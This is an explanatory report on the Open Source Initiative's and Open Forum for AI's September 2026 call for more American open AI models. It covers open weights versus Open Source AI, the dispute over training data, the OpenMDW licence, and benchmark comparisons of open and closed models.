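# The Open Source Initiative and the Open Forum for AI on the need for more US open models (September 2026)

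## What the Open Source Initiative and the Open Forum for AI said

On 15 September 2026 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, supported calls for the United States to develop more open AI models. Those calls use "open model" loosely to mean one that people outside the company that made it can download and run themselves. OSI's post, *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), links to "The U.S. Needs More Open Models", a statement by the Open Forum for AI (OFAI), a group led by Carnegie Mellon University. In the post, Katie Steen-James, OSI's senior US policy manager, briefly gives her reason for wanting more open models, which is that they "promote competition in AI through local control and lower costs".

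### Models, weights and APIs

The AI models at issue take in text, images or other data and compute an output, such as an answer to a question or a piece of code. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, learned in training. To train a model, a developer runs it on a very large body of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Running the finished model is called inference. Anyone who has a copy of the weights, the right software and a large enough computer can do inference without the developer's help.

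The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers use the model through a chat service or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model on someone else's computers and get the outputs back. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way. If a hospital builds a tool on a closed model to summarise patient notes, every note goes to the developer or to a cloud company that works with the developer. The hospital pays the price that company sets, and it has to adapt when the developer changes or retires the model. The Cato Institute, in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, adds that customers generally cannot modify such models, though some developers sell a limited form of further training through their APIs.

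The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files. The same hospital could copy them onto its own machines, keep the notes in the building, stay with one version for as long as it liked, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular task. It could also pay a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its servers and sells access to them, and switch to another if the price rose. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some open-weight models fit on a personal device while others need specialised machines. Anyone can download the large models, but an organisation has to own or rent the machines to run them.

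OSI uses the term "Open Source AI" for systems that people are free to use, study, modify and share, and that come with the materials needed to do so, not only the weights. In September, OFAI and OSI argued for Open Source AI and open-weight models together, and the word "open" in both titles covers both kinds of model.

### The two organisations

According to *Open Source Software, Public Policy, and the Stakes of Getting It Right* (Steen-James, 2026), OSI has maintained the Open Source Definition since the late 1990s. The Definition sets the conditions a software licence must meet for OSI to approve it as open source. OSI still approves licences, but in recent years it has expanded into public policy in the United States and Europe. It explained its US work in *The Open Source Community and U.S. Public Policy*, arguing that officials will make technology policy anyway, so people who work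 on open source should approach them early rather than wait for an invitation. Since 2024 OSI has also maintained a separate Open Source AI Definition.

Companies pay for some of OSI's work on AI. In June 2026 the Open Source Initiative (2026) announced a two-year Open Source AI Fellowship with Duke University. Its launch sponsors are Red Hat, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google, Automattic and Mozilla. The first fellow, Gabriel Toscano, is to analyse models released since OSI published its AI definition, and OSI gives the Gemma 4 family as an example. Google makes Gemma, so it has an interest in the result. AWS rents out computers that customers use to run open models. These ties are a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though they do not make OSI's arguments wrong.

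Carnegie Mellon launched OFAI, the younger of the two organizations, in 2024. The initial money came from the Omidyar Network, a self-described social change venture, the NobleReach Foundation, and the university itself. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Launches New Initiative for Human-Centered AI*, the founding partners were people running open source offices at the Georgia Institute of Technology, the University of Texas at Austin and George Washington University, and their colleagues. The Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative joined in support. Five people from outside the universities agreed to give feedback as fellows: Mike Linksvayer of GitHub, Jordan Usdan of Microsoft, Anik Bose of the investment firm BGV, Michelle Fang of the chip maker Cerebras, and Justin Fanelli, then acting chief technology officer of the US Navy. OFAI set up working groups on research,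 technical prototypes, policy recommendations, community engagement and talent for public service. It also planned a framework that would break openness in AI into its components.

In one description of OFAI, Carnegie Mellon University promised "holistic, objective expert advice". In the launch announcement, it also said that OFAI would advocate for wider involvement in AI and try to influence policy decisions. These two roles do not quite match, and the September statement is part of the advocacy. Its main theme dates from the launch, when Michele Jawando, a senior vice president of the Omidyar Network, said that open source AI lowers barriers and increases competition.

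OSI and OFAI overlap a good deal. OFAI's director at the launch, Sayeed Choudhury, ran Carnegie Mellon's open source office, advised the Omidyar Network and sat on OSI's board. OSI announced at the time that it was joining OFAI's founding team, and its then executive director, Stefano Maffulli, and his colleague Deb Bryant took part. By September 2026 OSI was OFAI's policy lead. When OSI "joins" OFAI in supporting a position, it is therefore endorsing a text it helped to write, so the two names are best counted as one judgement.

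### The September statement

Steen-James says OSI worked on the statement with other OFAI members, and that in it they "lay out the benefits of Open Source AI and open-weight models" compared with those of closed, proprietary ones. She names local control and lower costs as benefits, and competition as a result of both. Her two-paragraph post includes no prices, no count of American models and no example of a firm that gained from running its own model.

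In the request Steen-James quotes, OFAI's members want more "focus, investment, and collaboration from the full breadth of the innovation pipeline", so that open models develop faster. They say this will take a strategic approach "that moves beyond the status quo", with new technical and non-technical partners from industry, academia and government. As she reports it, they are asking for effort and money, not for new rules or the removal of old ones. She names no sum, agency or bill, and does not say whether the investment should come from taxpayers or companies.

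She also doesn't say whose calls OSI is supporting. Several groups had made such calls by then. In July, a group of technology companies had signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, that made much the same points about competition and customers' control.

The heading of the OSI post is worded like the title of "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published on Saturday 12 September. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported the essay that day. Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. OSI's post followed on Tuesday 15 September. Steen-James mentions neither Amodei nor the essay, so the likeness may be a deliberate answer or only a borrowed phrase.

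The heading also goes further than the text under it. "Frontier" usually means the most capable current models, so opening the frontier would mean releasing their weights. Steen-James asks for more open models but doesn't say how capable they should be. A reader could agree with her about less capable models and still want developers to keep the weights of the strongest ones private.

### How OSI arrived at it

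OSI and OFAI had already sent the government joint comments in May 2025, as part of a White House consultation on strategy for AI research and development. The comments went to the federal office that coordinates research on information technology. In a later summary, OSI said it had argued that confining AI development to proprietary systems puts smaller competitors and researchers at a disadvantage while rivals abroad gain ground.

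The more immediate occasion was press reports in July 2026 that the administration was considering restrictions on American access to open-weight models, particularly those from Chinese laboratories. Duane O'Brien, who had succeeded Maffulli as OSI's executive director, replied on 24 July with *Openness Made All of This Possible*. He began by noting that researchers published the transformer, the design at the heart of modern AI, for anyone to build on, and that developers of both closed and open models depend on open source software to train and run them. He cited research that puts the value of open source to its users at $8.8 trillion, and an estimate that companies would have to spend about 3.5 times as much as they do now to rebuild what they get from it. These figures make it plausible that shared components can be worth a great deal to an economy, but they cover software such as operating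 systems and programming libraries, not open AI models.

O'Brien had already made most of the September argument when he wrote about startups. A firm that runs an open model keeps its data on its own infrastructure, under its own security controls. It can keep using one version, inspect how the model behaves, fine-tune it, and run it without an internet connection. Without those models, he argued, startups would have to turn to a handful of proprietary APIs, at prices set by the same companies that were asking for restrictions. In this argument, control and cost are separate benefits to the customer, and losing open models hurts competition because the customer has fewer suppliers to choose from.

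O'Brien also argued that under a US ban, Chinese models would stay in use everywhere else, while American security researchers and government evaluators would lose the chance to examine them. That would depend on how the ban was written, since a ban on commercial use could still allow testing. He ended by calling for investment in evaluation research, open datasets, the security of the commons and the people who maintain it. His list is more specific than the request that Steen-James quoted in September.

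On 12 August Toscano supplied some numbers. In the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) he attributed the growing use of open models to two things, the wish for control and a favourable balance of cost and performance. Most of his figures come from a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser and one of the sponsors of his fellowship:

- The performance gap between open and closed models had narrowed to 3% by some measures, on certain tasks such as coding.
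- The cost of inference for open models had fallen between sixfold and fiftyfold in three years.
- Use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90% from one month to the next in June 2026.
- Open models accounted for 20% of use, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), but for only 4% of revenue.

The last of these is the strongest evidence about cost. If both shares describe the same market, closed models earned 96% of the revenue on 80% of the tokens, so an open model earned about a sixth as much per token as a closed one. That fits the claim of lower costs, though part of the difference may come from people using open models for easier work. The fall in inference costs is weaker evidence because closed models may have become cheaper too.

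Toscano himself concluded from the revenue figure that open models save money for those who adopt them but may leave those who maintain them without enough money to continue. He also reported that about 200 models, 0.01% of those on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there. So even when many open models are available, users can still rely heavily on a few of them and on the design decisions of the few developers who made them.

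The day after Toscano's post, OSI's members received a newsletter containing *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, in which O'Brien (2026) said the question was whether Washington would treat the commons that open source developers had built as a strength to protect or a threat to deter. O'Brien was still defending existing models, while the September statement went further and asked for new ones.

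O'Brien, OSI's director, listed the statement among several pieces of unfinished work in his next newsletter to members, *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026). The newsletter came out on 16 September, in the same week as OSI's call for more open models. OSI had encouraged the Linux Foundation, which supports many large open source projects, to submit its OpenMDW licence for review. O'Brien wrote that OSI still needed to find out whether the licences and processes it had used for software would suit models and AI systems, and he expected the work to be "messy".

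OSI has since discussed the subject at a series of meetings. Its representatives joined discussions of Open Source AI and digital sovereignty around the UN General Assembly, and on 8 October OSI concluded that open by itself "does very little but enables a lot". This is a more modest claim than the September post's, which was that open models promote competition, without further conditions. On 20 October Steen-James gave a session on public policy at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. OSI had advertised it in *OSI brings the State of the Source to All Things Open 2026* (2026) as a survey of issues from openness in AI to age verification, and published a post on the session on 30 November. The day after the conference, OSI held its first Open Source AI Salon, a working meeting on how people in different sectors can apply the Open Source AI Definition. The November newsletter,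 *Open Source AI Salons and What’s Next* (2026), included a look ahead at US open source policy.

### The links in the argument

The case for more American open models consists of six claims, and a reader may accept some and reject others.

1. "Open" picks out something definite. OSI and OFAI argue for open-weight models and Open Source AI in one breath, yet a company that wants only to run a model on its own servers may need nothing beyond the weights.
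2. The United States has too few open models. Local control and lower costs cannot establish this, because a startup that downloads Chinese weights gets both. In July O'Brien used these same benefits as reasons to keep Chinese models available. The case for American models in particular needs a further premise, for instance that Chinese models carry risks of their own or that their supply might stop.
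3. Running a model on one's own computers gives a degree of control that matters in practice, and enough organisations have the staff and machines to use it.
4. Open models cost less once the customer has paid for hardware and upkeep as well as for the model.
5. Control and lower costs lead to more competition. They might do so among the companies that host models and build products on them while doing little for competition among developers, who have to recover the cost of training.
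6. More investment and collaboration would produce the missing models, and somebody has reason to pay for models that earn as little as Toscano's figures suggest.

Even if all six are true, the recommendation could still be bad if releasing the weights of capable models does enough harm. Even the companies behind the July letter, reprinted in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), granted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can withdraw it from service, but it cannot recall open weights that other people have already downloaded.

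## What makes an AI model open

A developer can publish only a model's weights, or publish everything, including the training text. People call both "open", but a company that wants to run a model needs fewer files than a scientist who wants to explain how it works.

### The parts of a release

Steen-James discussed the difference between open weights and open source a day after the joint call, in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). She divides a model's components into data, weights and code. A finer division makes it easier to see what each one is useful for.

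| Component | With it, a user can | Without it, a user cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, fine-tune it and keep a copy | Use the model except through somebody else's service |
| Architecture (the plan of the network's layers and connections) | Load the weights correctly and study the design | Make sense of the weight files |
| Inference code, with the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens | Get outputs from the model | Run it, short of rewriting the program |
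| Training code | See the settings and filtering steps, and repeat or change them | Tell how the developer arrived at the weights |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from, or drop part of it and train again | Establish whether a given book or test question was in the data |
| Documentation | Learn what the developer built the model for and how it tested it | Judge the model except by testing it from scratch |
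| Licence | Use, change and pass on the files with legal permission | Count on having that permission |

Weights are no use without the architecture, configuration and tokenizer, as Dolan (2026) told OSI's licence reviewers on behalf of the Linux Foundation in *For Approval*, so developers usually publish these parts together. Steen-James overstates when she writes that open-weight models share nothing besides the weights. They usually lack the training code and an account of the data.

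As an example of what that rules out, she cites a study of OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to OLMo's training data and tracked how the model memorised or forgot it using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Someone with only the finished weights could fine-tune new facts into a model and see how long they lasted, but could not be sure that the facts were new to it or examine its earlier stages.

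In August, James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), made a broader case in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). He calls a release of weights alone "open distribution" and says it prevents whole lines of research. He argues that outsiders then cannot study how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, audit how fairly it represents different populations, or test new architectures at the scale where new behaviour appears. The first example is the most convincing, since nobody can relate a model to data they have never seen. But an auditor can measure how a model describes different groups from its outputs alone, and needs the data only to find out where a bias came from. Testing a new architecture at scale takes many computers, which published data would not supply.

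Landay also argues that nearly every major advance in model architecture, including the transformer, came from published research that other laboratories could question and build on. This is a good reason to publish methods but a weaker one to publish data, because a developer could describe its architecture and training in full while keeping its training text private.

IT-Online's *What is Open Weights?* (2026) quotes OSI as saying that weights alone can suffice for some low-stakes applications but not for healthcare, autonomous vehicles or financial underwriting, where people need to know how the developer built the model. A hospital can still learn a lot by running an open-weight model on its own past cases and counting the errors. An account of the training data would help the hospital guess which kinds of patients its test had left out.

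### The Open Source AI Definition

OSI's answer to the question of what a developer has to publish is OSAID 1.0. According to the Open Source Initiative, an AI system is Open Source AI if its developer makes it available under terms, and in a way, that give everyone four freedoms:

- to use the system for any purpose without asking permission;
- to study how it works and inspect its components;
- to modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
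- to share it, with or without modifications, for any purpose.

People can exercise these freedoms only if they have what OSI calls the preferred form for making modifications. The phrase comes from software, where a developer has to supply the source code that programmers edit, not just the program that a computer runs. For machine learning, OSI requires the developer to provide three things. The first is the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings, under terms that OSI approves. The second is the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under OSI-approved licences. The third is "data information".

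The standard for data information is that a skilled person could use it to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer has to do the following:

- describe all the training data completely, including any that it cannot share: where the data came from, what they cover, and how it obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered them;
- list all the publicly available training data and say where to get them;
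- list all the training data that people can obtain from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get them.

A developer that trained a model on patient records may withhold the records but has to describe them in detail. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the description is meant to let another hospital assemble a dataset of identical structure from its own patients. That hospital's model might still behave differently, and OSI does not say how close "substantially equivalent" has to be. Outsiders also cannot check a description against records they are not allowed to see.

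OSI's two accounts of the rule on training data do not quite match. In its answers, OSI says that developers must share any training data that others may copy, modify and pass on. The definition requires only the description and the lists, and the French technology site Clubic, in *Open source ou open weights*, also finds no clause that obliges anyone to publish the dataset. The difference matters for a developer that compiled a dataset itself and never put it online, because under the text of the definition it could describe the dataset without publishing it.

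The same conditions apply whether a developer calls its release a system, a model or a set of weights. In OSI's sense, "open source weights" must come with the code and data information behind them, so they are not the same as "open weights".

### Three releases, sorted

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed for agents running on local machines. Its weights are available under Apache 2.0, according to *Editor's Pick* (2026) from The DropTimes, a news site about web software. OSI approved this licence for software long ago, and it lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files, even commercially, without paying Meta. Releasing the weights this way makes Muse Glimmer an open-weight model. To meet OSI's standard for Open Source AI, Meta would also have to publish its training code and information about its training data.

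Meta's earlier Llama 4 does not qualify as Open Source AI because of its licence. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* describes how custom licences often use the language of the four freedoms while restricting some of them. One licence for Alibaba's Qwen models limits use in products with more than 100 million active users. OSI finds similar restrictions in the Llama licence and, for Llama 4, a clause that bans use within the European Union. These terms may never affect a small American firm, but the licences would stop covering a startup that grew very large or, with Llama 4, expanded into Europe. Publishing more data would not make a model with such a licence Open Source AI. The classification applies to each release, not to the company, and Alibaba's licences vary. In August it released the weights of a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, under Apache 2.0.

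OLMo passes every step. Ai2 released its weights, code, full training dataset and checkpoints, and volunteers who tested drafts of OSI's definition in 2024 concluded that it qualified. More recently, the Institute of Foundation Models published six models under the name K2 Horizon with weights, code, checkpoints, and "training data or detailed data-construction information", as The DropTimes put it. Either can be enough under OSAID, so someone who wants the actual data would have to check which parts of K2 Horizon come with data and which with a description.

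No official body rules on whether a model meets the definition, so a developer that calls its model Open Source AI is judging its own compliance unless an outsider checks. The Open Source Initiative says in its report on making the definition that volunteers set out to review 13 systems, but most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. OLMo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. OSI concluded that it should keep approving licences but not individual systems. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward*, which supports the definition, concluded instead that compliance would have to cover systems as well as licences.

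Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe OSI requires. The ten criteria printed under this finding come from OSI's older definition of open source software, which has no rule about training data, so the finding must rest on OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). Models released with their training data do exist, though none was among the sixteen. In the same report, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model with weights, data and training code. That description fits Apertus, the model of two Swiss federal universities.

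Permissive licences are much more common than data recipes. The Open Source Initiative noted in August that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's earlier edition had an OSI-approved licence. Open weights are more common still. Clubic cites a French catalogue in which 131 of 255 ranked language models had open weights in early November.

### The dispute over training data

Developers and lawyers have argued about the definition since OSI published it. A year later, FOSS Force (2025), a news site about free software, reported that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, still rejected it. Critics usually complained that OSI does not require open training data, that "open source" should not apply to AI at all, and that broadening the term would make it meaningless.

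Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, thinks it works for AI without changes. As FOSS Force quotes him, both the software around the model and the training data must meet the definition, because the training data are the model's source code. A developer would have to publish every text it used under terms that let anyone alter and redistribute it. Even OLMo could fail this strict test if its dataset includes web pages whose authors never gave that permission.

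OSI replies that training data do not work like source code. When a programmer edits the source and rebuilds a program, only the edited part changes. Training is much less predictable, and even the original developer may struggle to repeat it. OSI adds that people who adapt a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. It also points out that some data, such as medical records and some Indigenous knowledge, cannot lawfully be shared, and that other data are in the public domain in some countries but not in others. OSI expects that requiring all the data would limit Open Source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. Under the present rule, open and closed developers can train on the same kinds of data.

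The evidence that practitioners can do without training data is thin. In early 2024, about thirty volunteers in four groups voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share a system. They rated training code, inference code, architecture and parameters as required, but training datasets only as "maybe required". OSI says it drew the line between "maybe" and "likely" arbitrarily, as a hypothesis, and then tested whether a definition that didn't require training data would admit Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States, and still exclude Llama, Grok and Phi. The rule is therefore based partly on a prior view of which models deserved the label. OSI called its position on training data the most contentious outcome of the process.

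A contributor to OSI's forum, in the thread *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?*, objected that fine-tuning is like changing a browser's settings and that other modifications are impossible without the training data. The contributor gave the example of reducing a language model's vocabulary, but engineers can cut entries from a vocabulary and repair the damage with further training on other text. A clearer example is a publisher that wants a model with no trace of a particular set of books, which requires training again from scratch on all the other training data. OSI says its definition makes this sort of rebuilding possible. That is true provided the publisher can still get the listed data, but OSI admits that links to public data decay.

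Other people think OSI demands too much. In March 2025, Joomla Community Magazine reported the complaint that no major commercial release met the definition. A standard that hardly any important model meets does little to help buyers choose between models. Companies that want to deploy a model also need the weights far more than the data, since few could afford to train a large model again. *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, another contributor's post on OSI's forum, argues against this view. It says that a developer can put a permissive licence on the weights, which are a single derived component, and get credit for openness while disclosing nothing about how it made them. The comparison with software supports the post's argument, since most people who use open source programs never read the code but benefit because a few others do.

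OSI had planned to revise the definition by the last quarter of 2026. In November, its website still listed version 1.0, and its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) described a new series of meetings as a discussion of the definition's future.

### Openness by degrees

Another response is to ask which parts of a model are open, rather than whether the whole model is. In 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together about forty researchers and practitioners. The resulting framework describes openness separately for each layer of an AI system, from the data to the finished product. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a primer for policymakers, *AI Openness*, in 2025. It describes degrees of openness and explains why the software term "open source" does not fit AI well.

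Governments have moved the same way. On 2 June 2026 the G7 digital ministers published a paper, written with advice from OSI among others, that said the openness of an AI "is not binary" and proposed four tiers. RedMonk, an analyst firm that studies software developers, agreed, arguing that source code is either open or not but that people will have to place AI on a spectrum. Its article *The G7 on Open Source vs. Open Weights* adds that the ministers called the meanings of "open source" and "open weights" contested, which RedMonk reads as an implicit rejection of the existing definitions, including OSI's.

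A scale describes the real releases better than a pass-or-fail definition like OSAID, because it distinguishes Llama 4 from Muse Glimmer, and Muse Glimmer from K2 Horizon. But a funding agency or a court still has to decide which tier is enough for its purpose, and that reopens the argument about training data. Stanford HAI has chosen the top class, "Open Science", of the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation scheme for grading releases. As HAI describes the class, developers release the code, the tooling, and the training data or "a thoroughly documented, auditable account" of them. This is close to OSAID, but usefully adds that the account must be auditable.

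OSI has room for this approach. It describes its definition as a baseline and says that other bodies are free to demand more.

### A licence for the whole package

The familiar open source licences were written for software, but a model release also includes weights, data and documents, to which copyright, patent and database law may apply differently. Courts have not settled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights, so OSI refers to "terms" for weights and "licences" for code. Many developers have responded by writing their own licences. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that unfamiliar, restrictive and unclear drafting creates a legal risk that a real open source licence does not.

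The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW is a short licence that covers everything a developer includes in a release. Dolan says academic researchers asked for such a licence because they found it hard to work out which licence to attach to which file. The licence lets anyone "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", under whatever rights apply, as long as they pass on the licence and the notices. It places no limits on what people do with the model's outputs. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026) reports that the project had counted 48 models and groups of releases from 12 publishers under the licence by the end of August 2026. NVIDIA alone had adopted the latest version, 1.1, for 19 models.

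The Linux Foundation had been calling OpenMDW an open source licence since 2025 without asking the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to approve it. Brian Behlendorf, who used to work with the foundation, raised this on an OSI mailing list in June 2025, in the thread *OpenMDW license*. Large companies had already adopted the licence when OSI encouraged a submission in 2026, so it was a good test of whether OSI's software procedures suit models. Dolan submitted it on 13 August.

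Most of the argument since then has concerned one clause. A person who uses the materials loses the licence if they sue anyone on the ground that the materials infringe a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first. Several approved licences have a similar clause for patents, but a copyright suit is an unusual trigger. For example, a novelist who runs an OpenMDW model at home can sue its developer for copying her book into the weights, but she then has to stop relying on the licence. If she sues only over something the model wrote, she keeps the licence. Dolan defended the clause by arguing that nobody should enjoy a licence to materials while telling a court that they are unlawful. He added that people who train models on large bodies of existing work have more to fear from copyright than from patents. He later cited one OSI-approved licence with a comparable provision.

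Fontana also warned OSI against creating a looser standard for "AI licences", since somebody could use OpenMDW for ordinary code without a model. Dolan agreed, and said the Linux Foundation wanted OSI to judge OpenMDW as a plain software licence. OSI's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) lists 102 messages between 13 and 31 August. OSI had announced no decision by mid-September.

Approval of OpenMDW would give developers one dependable set of terms, but it would not settle the dispute over data. The license covers only the materials a developer chooses to provide, so a company can publish weights, disclose nothing about the training data, and still comply. The fear of copyright claims that led to the disputed clause also gives companies a reason not to list the books and websites they used.

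### What "more open models" would require

If "open models" means open-weight models, an American developer could supply one quickly by publishing the weights of a model it already has, along with the files needed to run them. What businesses could do with the model would depend on its licence. A permissive licence would let any business run the model, fine-tune it and sell what it built, but terms like Llama 4's would exclude some businesses. Those permissions are nearly everything the argument from local control and lower costs requires.

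Open Source AI in OSI's sense takes more preparation. The developer has to clean up and release its training code, and know its training data well enough to describe all of it. That is easiest for a team that keeps records from the first day. A company with a finished model might have to reconstruct those records, and its description of the data would show possible plaintiffs what it had used. Perens's stricter version would need large collections of text that anyone may redistribute, so the work would begin with the data, well before training.

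OSI and OFAI set no minimum level of openness, so a government could meet their call for more open models by persuading companies to publish more weights or by paying universities to build more models like OLMo. Publishing more weights would do little for the research that Landay has in mind, while the university models would help businesses only if they were good enough to use.

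## Whether the United States has too few open models

In September, Steen-James asked for more American open models without counting the existing ones. "Too few" could mean that the best American models are worse than those people can download from elsewhere, that companies release new ones too rarely, or that hardly anyone uses them, and each claim needs different evidence. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report with the House select committee on China that the United States "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the ...". This finding concerns quality and price, and could be true however many models American companies release.

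### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, counting the time from the release of the first closed model to reach a given test score to the release of an open model that matches it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level. But by June the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had scored 60. A lag of a few months can therefore mean a sizeable difference in capability.

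The research group Epoch AI makes the same comparison with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. That threshold is generous to open models, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher. The gap in score averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

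In September Mozilla estimated a similar lag, about 4.4 months, from the length of task that models can complete. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by the time it would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). It put the doubling time for open models at 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in under a year, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's finding that the lag had grown slightly.

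These estimates probably understate how far open models lag, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of about seven months on Epoch's own furniture assembly test and six to seven months in cyber capability. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so Epoch cannot score them.

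How much a lag matters depends on the work, since a model that is good enough for a job stays good enough when a better one comes out. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025. That is surely too strong, but they contrasted R1 with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which they said could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

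### The best American open model

The top open-weight models in Epoch's comparison are Chinese, so its four-month figure does not measure the American lag. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's closed o1 had scored 142.8 the previous December, so the American open model was at least seven months behind. Eleven days before gpt-oss, Alibaba had released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.8, a level OpenAI's closed o3 had passed only in April. The margins of error for the two open models overlap, but Willison (2025) quotes Artificial Analysis as ranking them in the same order and noting that gpt-oss-120b was much smaller.

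At the end of May 2026 the best American open model was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 48 points, against 54 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had put the closed leader, GPT-5.5, at 60. American open models trailed Chinese ones by about as much as Chinese ones trailed the closed frontier. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 57, and the standings were roughly the same when OSI and OFAI published their statement.

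Artificial Analysis has since moved to a harder index, so its newer scores are lower and not comparable with those above. In late November its *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and the best American model, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines Lab, at 31. Much of that difference is associated with size, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion. Inkling 2 Small scored nearly as high as two models closer to its size, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (552 billion parameters), which scored 33, and GLM-5.3 (753 billion), which scored 32.

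Amazon published a larger one, Ergo, on 1 December. Amazon (2026) reported these percentages of tasks solved at the first attempt:

| Model | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo (US, open-weight) | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small (US, open-weight) | 67.3 | 2.9 | 51.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open-weight) | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, April 2026) | 69.2 | 6.3 | 55.3 |
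| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |

On DeepSWE, the best open models beat Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On scientific work they are far behind, and on Amazon's private tasks Ergo trails Opus 5.5 by 20 points. Amazon drew those tasks from its own businesses, which may partly explain why Ergo beat Kimi on them. Ergo also beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, suggesting a lag of no more than about seven months on these tasks. But OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger closed models in November, so the gap to the frontier is probably larger than the table shows.

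Ergo did less well in an outside ranking. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported that it came fourth among open models and 32nd among all models on the Agent Arena Index, four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small.

### American releases since August 2025

The number of American open models is harder to call a shortage. The main releases include:

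| Developer | Model | Parameters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 20 and 120 billion | August 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | Early 2026 |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | April 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | August 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | By November 2026 |
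| Reflection | Beam 1.0 | 501 billion | By November 2026 |
| Amazon | Ergo | 1.1 trillion | December 2026 |

Ai2 also released OLMo 3 in 2025, and IBM publishes the Granite family. Meta has released Muse Spark Open as well as the closed Muse Spark, which came out in April 2026.

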